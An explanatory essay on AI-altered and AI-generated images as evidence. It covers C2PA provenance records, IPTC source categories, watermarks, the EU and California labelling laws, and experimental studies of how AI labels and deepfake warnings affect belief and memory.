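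Everybody knew that the White House had presented the altered arrest photograph, but this did little to protect viewers. Knowing who presented an image protects viewers only if the presenter is willing to correct its errors. Viewers learned of the change because the original was already public, which did not depend on the White House's honesty. The damage may also extend to unaltered pictures, because viewers have less reason to trust an official account's genuine photographs if it treats altered arrest photographs as memes.

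The *New England Journal of Medicine* responded differently to an altered picture the same year, retracting a publication over a clinical image that had been manipulated with AI. Doctors study such images partly to learn what a disease looks like, so they rely on details that the written diagnosis may not mention. Even if the patient had the disease described, an altered image could teach doctors to look for the wrong signs in the next patient. A correct diagnosis would therefore not excuse the image, just as the cyclist's lamp being on would not excuse his false photograph.

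Habgood-Coote thinks that certain penalties keep photographs trustworthy. Retraction is a penalty of this sort, but it informs only people who go back to the journal. A lecturer who copied the image into her slides before the retraction still has a picture that looks like a record, and neither she nor her students can learn of the retraction from the picture itself.

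## Labels and provenance data: how they work and what viewers make of them

Provenance data is information attached to a file that records how, when and with what tool somebody made or altered it. If the clinical image on the lecturer's slide had included such data, her students might have learned of the alteration by inspecting the image. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for provenance data and calls a signed record of this kind a Content Credential.

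### A signed record, step by step

Suppose the passer-by's phone supports the standard and the insurer has software that can read the record.

1. The phone lists what it did. Its statements, called assertions, might record that the camera captured the picture at 11.52 p.m. and that software then reduced the noise.
2. The phone ties this list to the picture by computing a hash, a number of 256 binary digits that depends on every part of the file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can make a second picture with the same one.
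3. The phone combines the assertions and the hash into a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Only someone with that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with a matching public key.
4. The insurer's software computes the hash again from the picture she received and compares it with the one in the record. It then checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

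If the cyclist had brightened the handlebars after the phone signed the record, the hashes would no longer match. The standard also includes a list of trusted time-stamp services (C2PA, 2025), so an outside body can confirm that the record existed by a certain time.

A successful check proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that neither the picture nor the record has changed since. It does not prove that the scene was real. Someone could display the nephew's generated picture on a good screen and photograph it with a phone that signs its photographs. The record would correctly list a camera capture and the signature would be valid, but the lamp in the picture would still be AI-generated. C2PA acknowledges that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is true.

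The record is itself testimony about how the picture was made. The insurer can't see that the phone's software only reduced noise, so she takes the word of the signer, usually the company behind the phone or the editing program. She relies on the signer to have written software that lists changes correctly and to have kept its keys safe. This is partly like reading an instrument, since the phone writes the record automatically, but the signature also identifies a company she can hold responsible if the list is false. Magnus would point out that she relies on that company only for the picture's history.

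The history may have gaps. If the passer-by cropped her photograph in a program that does not support the standard, nothing would record the crop. If she then opened it in a program that does, C2PA holds that the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop, although the signer may not know what she cut out. That could matter if she had cropped out a second bicycle with a bright lamp.

The basic standard also leaves out who took the picture, partly to protect people such as those who film police violence. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* describes an extension that lets a named person add her own signature to particular statements. The passer-by could use it to vouch for the time and place, which no phone company can do.

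### The IPTC source categories

A signed record is more useful if every program uses the same words for the same process. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, maintains a list of "digital source types" for this purpose. These are the most relevant categories from the list (IPTC, 2024), with examples from the collision.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
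|---|---|---|
| Digital capture | A camera or recorder captured a real scene | The passer-by's photograph, if her phone took a single frame |
| Multi-frame computational capture | A device merged several frames without generative AI | The same photograph, if her phone combined several exposures |
| Algorithmically altered media | An algorithm made corrections, such as sharpening, that left the main content alone | The shop's frame after ordinary noise reduction |
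| Edited using generative AI | A generative model enhanced, corrected or extended a picture | The shop's frame after AI sharpening |
| Composite including generative AI elements | Someone combined several elements, at least one of them generated | A photograph of the junction with a generated bicycle pasted in |
| Created using generative AI | A model trained on captured content produced the item | The nephew's picture |

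Algorithmic alteration and editing with generative AI are the hardest categories to tell apart. The list gives sharpening as an example of algorithmic alteration, yet the shopkeeper's software may have sharpened a gleam of chrome into a lamp. Whether that changed the "main content" depends on what the viewer wants to know. The driver's lawyer would say it did, but the change wouldn't matter to someone trying to identify the restaurant.

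A program can write the category into the file's ordinary metadata or into a C2PA record. Ordinary metadata has no signature, so anyone can change "created using generative AI" to "digital capture" with free software. IPTC also gives guidance for text, so a program could mark the summary of the interviews as AI-generated, but the insurer would not learn from that label that the summary left out the waiter's "I think".

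### Watermarks and how marks get lost

C2PA concedes that people can remove its records. A screenshot of a signed photograph is a new file with the same picture but no record, and many websites discard metadata when they process uploads. An invisible watermark is harder to lose because it is in the picture itself. The generator changes the brightness or colour of many pixels in a pattern too faint to notice, and a matching detector checks the image for that pattern. The pattern can survive compression and modest cropping because it is spread over so many pixels.

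The watermark may carry a code that leads to a copy of the full record stored online. A program can also find a stored record without any mark in the picture, by computing a rough summary of how the picture looks and searching a database for a match. This lookup fails if the record was never stored or the picture has changed too much.

Each kind of mark can be removed. Cropping removes a visible label in the corner, a screenshot removes a signed record, and heavy editing or redrawing by another model can erase a watermark. People who run a generator on their own computer can often switch its marks off. Someone could also try to discredit a genuine photograph by passing it through a generator that changes almost nothing but adds its watermark.

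A missing mark is therefore poor evidence that a picture is genuine, and because most cameras and editing programs have never signed their files, it is also poor evidence that a picture is fake. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies behind generative systems, to mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in machine-readable form. Deployers, who use such systems professionally, must disclose when they present a deepfake or publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Act's definition of a deepfake, which includes pictures of existing objects, places and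 events that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

These duties began on 2 August 2026. A late amendment gave providers with systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending law is dated 8 July and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, notes that nobody has to label content published before August.

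A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. The Commission's AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years because marking and detection methods change quickly.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August. It applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains. Their providers must embed a hidden disclosure in the content and offer a free detection tool. For visible labels, providers must only "offer the user the option" of including one, according to the statute's text in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*. Large platforms must start checking for provenance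 data on 1 January 2027, and cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must let users add a hidden disclosure to what they capture, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*.

Both laws apply to edited pictures, with limits. California's visible option covers images, video and audio that a system "created or altered". The European marking duty also covers manipulated content, but Article 50 exempts systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. AI sharpening could fall on either side of that exemption. If the shopkeeper's software only made the bicycle's outline crisper, its supplier could plausibly claim the exemption, but not if the software invented a lamp. The supplier cannot know in advance which it will do. California's law would probably not apply to a specialist forensic tool, because the tool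 would have too few users.

Labelling laws cover AI summaries less fully than pictures. California's law does not cover text. The European marking duty does, though a provider might argue that a faithful summary is exempt because it does not substantially alter the meaning of its source. The duty to tell readers that text is AI-generated applies only to text published on matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An AI summary in an insurer's private file would therefore need no visible label. The nephew would not need one for his picture either, because the Act does not count someone who uses AI for personal purposes as a deployer.

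### What labels do to belief

Even viewers who see a label may not draw the right conclusion from it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, either unlabelled or with one of several labels. In the experiment with 3,223 participants, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's main claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small change that would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the 44th. The label "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations. In the other experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

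Because every post in those experiments was misleading, any loss of belief was an improvement. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested the label on true headlines as well as false ones, with 4,976 American and British participants. It lowered the perceived accuracy of both, whether a person or AI had written them. Participants assumed that AI had written the labeled headlines entirely by itself, but they did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false".

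Höltervennhoff and colleagues found the same problem with pictures. More than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU judged 24 posts that paired true or false claims with generated or human-made images. Labels on the generated images made people less likely to believe the accompanying claims, whether false or true. The true posts were somewhat artificial because the researchers could not find enough real examples and rewrote the captions of false posts instead.

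Labels can also affect unlabeled items. In the same survey, participants found false claims beside human-made images more credible when other posts carried AI labels. Perhaps they reasoned that a picture without a label was a real photograph, and then believed its caption. But a real photograph can have a false caption, such as one that names the wrong town for a flood.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured this side effect more directly. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with genuine photographs and half with AI-made or AI-altered images, and asked whether each event had happened. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. On a scale from 0 to 1, labels lowered the ratings of labelled images by about 0.09 and raised the ratings of unlabelled images by about 0.02.

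That increase was 0.024 for genuine photographs, which people were right to believe, and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, which is too small to distinguish from chance. But on a platform that missed most fakes, even a small increase for each missed fake could add up. Pawelczyk and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which adding "Verified" labels to checked headlines removed a similar side effect, and suggest that a label such as "Human-made" might do the same for pictures.

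The effect of labels on text varies more. In an experiment with over 400 people, described by The Debrief, an AI label made false scientific posts more credible and correct ones less so. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, reports that labels did not change how much policy messages persuaded more than 1,500 Americans, though most of them believed the labels. This second result may be reasonable, because a reader can judge an argument about paying student athletes on its merits without knowing who or what wrote it, whereas a picture's value as evidence depends on how it was made.

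### Deepfakes that still influence warned viewers

The studies of labels mostly measured whether a label made people believe a claim a little less. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, asked whether people could disregard a video after learning it was fake. For their second experiment, they filmed an actor playing John Carter, an invented local official, admitting in a bar to taking a bribe. They also made a deepfake of the scene with another man's face. The 275 American participants each watched one version, with or without a warning, and rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), where 0 meant "impossible to say".

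| Warning before the video | Guilt rating, genuine video | Guilt rating, deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" | 1.49 | 0.73 |
| This video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake" | 1.29 | 0.62 |

A comparison group averaged −0.29 after seeing a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession. The specific warning therefore removed much, but not all, of the deepfake's influence. It also weakened the influence of the genuine confession when the researchers falsely attached the warning to that video. The general warning made people less sure of Carter's guilt without making them more likely to think the video was fake, so Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings.

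Many people who accepted the warning still relied on the video. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who were warned said they thought the video was a deepfake, but more than half of those 52 still called Carter guilty because of what it showed. In a third experiment, the video showed a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, and half of the 30 people who accepted the warning still believed her confession.

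There are two reasons for caution. The people who accepted the warning seem to include some who answered only "maybe", and someone who thinks a video may be genuine can reasonably give it some weight. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that their stories were fictional. Because Carter exists only in the experiment, a participant might have taken the video as the story's way of revealing his guilt, much as filmgoers accept that a character committed a murder. They found no sign of this in participants' written explanations but do not rule it out.

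*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of a case similar to the insurer's, an invented hit-and-run. The study consisted of two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. In a deepfake podcast clip, a woman says she recognised the driver as a local politician. The warning again reduced the clip's influence without removing it. Some participants also heard that the woman had fraud convictions, but this and the warning together cut the clip's effect on guilt ratings by only about half. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in their understanding of an event, so participants continued to suspect the politician because nobody had offered another culprit.

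A video may also keep affecting how viewers feel about a person after they stop believing it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to think that deepfakes of politicians were real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had largely faded within a week.

### Edited pictures and false memories

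Spearing's deepfake shows a fake witness describing a crash, not the crash itself. Psychologists have long known that written statements can also keep influencing people after they are retracted. These videos therefore don't show that pictures have a special influence on viewers. A study of memory comes closer to testing that.

In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs for two minutes, had them play Pac-Man for another two, and then showed them a second set of images. One group saw the same photographs again. Another saw versions in which AI had altered 12 of the pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. A third saw short AI-generated videos made from the original pictures, and a fourth saw videos made from the altered ones. Everyone then answered questions about the original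 photographs, with the relevant detail masked.

On the 12 questions about altered details, people who had seen the originals twice gave 2.3 false answers on average, compared with 3.8 for those who had seen the altered pictures and 4.6 for those who had seen videos made from them. The video group was also more confident in its false memories than the comparison group. All the groups saw the label "AI-enhanced image", which did not state what had changed. The label did not prevent the errors, but the experiment cannot show how much it helped because no group went without it.

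Axios' *Deepfakes and false memories* (2019) describes how obviously doctored photographs of the 2011 royal wedding and the 2012 Olympic torch relay influenced some viewers despite written disclaimers. But deepfakes may be no worse in this respect than older methods. Gillian Murphy, who led a study of false memories from deepfakes, said her results did not point to a "uniquely powerful threat", according to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*.

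Telling viewers to treat an image as testimony does not stop it from affecting them as perception does. A label can undercut a viewer's belief that the lamp was on, but she has still had the experience of seeing a lit lamp. If she later remembers the lamp and forgets the label, she will treat that memory like any other. She may be blameless for believing that the lamp was on, but she will not know that it was, even if she is right.

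This could damage the insurer's other evidence. Suppose the shopkeeper showed his sharpened frame to the woman at the bus stop before she drew her sketch. The frame had an evidential ratio of about 1.6 for the lit lamp in the trial described earlier, and the sketch had a ratio of 3. If the insurer treats them as independent, she will multiply the two ratios and raise the probability that the lamp was on from 20 to about 54 per cent. If the woman drew the lamp only because she had seen it in the frame, the sketch adds nothing and the probability should be about 28 per cent. A label on the frame would help the insurer only if she also asked what the woman had looked at.

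### Labels that describe the change

A label that reads only "AI" or "AI-enhanced" can mislead the insurer about the shopkeeper's frame. If she assumes, as Altay and Gilardi's participants did, that AI made the whole thing, she will ignore the position of the van, which the camera recorded. Or she may take "AI-enhanced" to mean a little polishing and trust the lamp. A more useful label would give her a reason to doubt the lamp but not the van: "Software sharpened this frame and may have added the light at the handlebars. Original attached."

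Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* argues on similar grounds that labels should reflect whether a change matters to the audience, not just which technique produced it. Wittenberg and colleagues' results give this some support, since the label "Manipulated" reduced belief in misleading posts more than "AI-generated" did, but Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between "AI-generated" and "Misleading". Neither experiment tested a label that named the altered detail, so the case for such labels still rests mainly on reasoning about what viewers need to know.

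Specific labels also have drawbacks. Somebody must decide which details matter, and a company that labels millions of pictures a day cannot ask each viewer what they want to find out. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) notes that detailed labels can raise trust but also make people suspicious. A list of altered details might even produce the side effect that Pawelczyk and colleagues found, but within a single picture. An insurer who reads that software may have added the lamp could conclude that everything else came from the camera, including a number plate that the software had guessed.

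Attaching the original reduces that risk, because she can check the plate as well as the lamp. It may also help with the gap that Spearing and colleagues describe, since she can replace the lamp with the smear. The order probably matters too. If the shopkeeper sends the original first, she will at least see how little the camera recorded before she forms a memory of the software's lamp.
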